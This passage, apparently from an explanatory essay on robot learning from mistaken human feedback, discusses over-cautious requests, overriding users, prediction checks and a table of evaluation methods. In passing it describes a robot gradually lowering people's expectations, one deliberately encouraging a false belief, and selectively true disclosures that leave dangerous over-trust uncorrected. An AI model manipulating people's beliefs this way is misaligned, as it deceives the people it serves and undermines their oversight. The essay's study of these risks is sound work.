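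A limit on the speed of change wouldn't stop the courier robot from lowering expectations gradually, and it could delay an urgent, honest warning. Beliefs about dynamics allow a better test, because engineers can measure the true dynamics, T. They can ask people to predict what the machine will do before and after it influences them, and check whether the predictions become more accurate. BAIT's influence setting would probably fail this test.

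Tian and colleagues' teaching robot first exaggerated the drift of its arm, so it briefly encouraged a false belief to produce a more accurate one later. A test of only the final predictions would not count that against the robot, which seems reasonable in a one-minute exercise but less so in traffic. A manufacturer could also tell drivers about every situation in which they are needlessly cautious, but not about those in which they trust the car too much. Each statement would be true and the average prediction might improve, but the most dangerous errors would remain. Auditors should therefore count errors of needless caution and excessive trust separately.

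### What people ask for and what they would ask for if they knew

A designer who discovers that a request rests on a false belief still has to decide whether to follow it. In Case A, the person asks for the detour, but with the same reward function and accurate beliefs they would ask for the shortcut. There is a good argument for giving them the shortcut, because they want the robot to arrive safely and asked for the detour only because they were mistaken about how to achieve that.

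But the designer may be wrong about the reason for the request. Suppose the robot's program assigns probability p to a false belief and 1 − p to a real dislike of edges. If the belief is false, taking the shortcut gains 4 points over the detour. If the person dislikes each edge tile by 29 points (the figure a learner inferred earlier from similar choices), the shortcut is worth 6 − 58 = −52 points to them, 54 less than the detour. Overriding the request therefore has the higher expected value only when p is above 54/58, or about 93 per cent. Few programs could infer beliefs reliably enough to justify that much confidence, and asking the person takes very little effort.

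People may also know things that the designer doesn't. Someone who says a path is slippery may have seen ice that the robot's sensors missed. A passenger who thinks the car is about to skid is frightened even if it has plenty of grip, which is some reason to slow down.

When there is time, the robot should state the relevant fact and let the person choose again. If someone still wants the detour after learning that the ground is firm, the robot should take it. When there isn't time, whether the robot follows the request should depend on the possible harm. A delivery robot can follow an over-cautious request and explain later that it was unnecessary, but it shouldn't take a route where it could fall on someone below just because its user thinks the ground is firm. On a road, caution can also cause harm, because a vehicle that stops unexpectedly can be hit from behind.

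### Checks for designers

The easiest check is to ask evaluators what they expect before asking what they prefer. A designer can pause a video of the robot at the cliff edge, ask how likely it is to slip, and then ask which route is better. If the preference question came first, people might adjust their prediction to justify their choice. Asking about slipping could put the idea into people's minds, so it makes sense to leave that question out for a random half of the evaluators and compare the two groups' preferences.

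Prediction questions are practical to use in online studies. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car and then completed four prediction tasks.

| Check | What researchers have tested | What is only reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what people expect before what they prefer | Stated expectations went with differences in feedback in the Elfie and umbrella studies | Using the answers will produce a better robot |
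| Tell evaluators the measured dynamics, then ask again | Describing the ground differently changed people's feedback | Evaluators will keep applying the facts through long sessions |
| Test people's predictions as well as their confidence | Hospital staff felt they understood points on which they had barely improved | Owners who pass a test will supervise better for years |
| Show supervisors critical states | People distinguished a better driving program from a worse one | They will take over in time |
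| Let drivers experience rare failures safely | Simulator drivers became more alert after meeting a problem once | Occasional refreshers will keep them alert |
| Limit what a robot may sacrifice to meet expectations | Safe explicable planning worked in simulations and on physical robots | Designers will set the right limit for a public road |
| Store evaluators' predictions with their feedback | No trial | Investigators could trace a bad reward function to a false belief |

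Stored predictions would also be useful after a software update. If the update makes a car start braking for parked lorries, the manufacturer could find the people who had predicted it would not, and ask them again.
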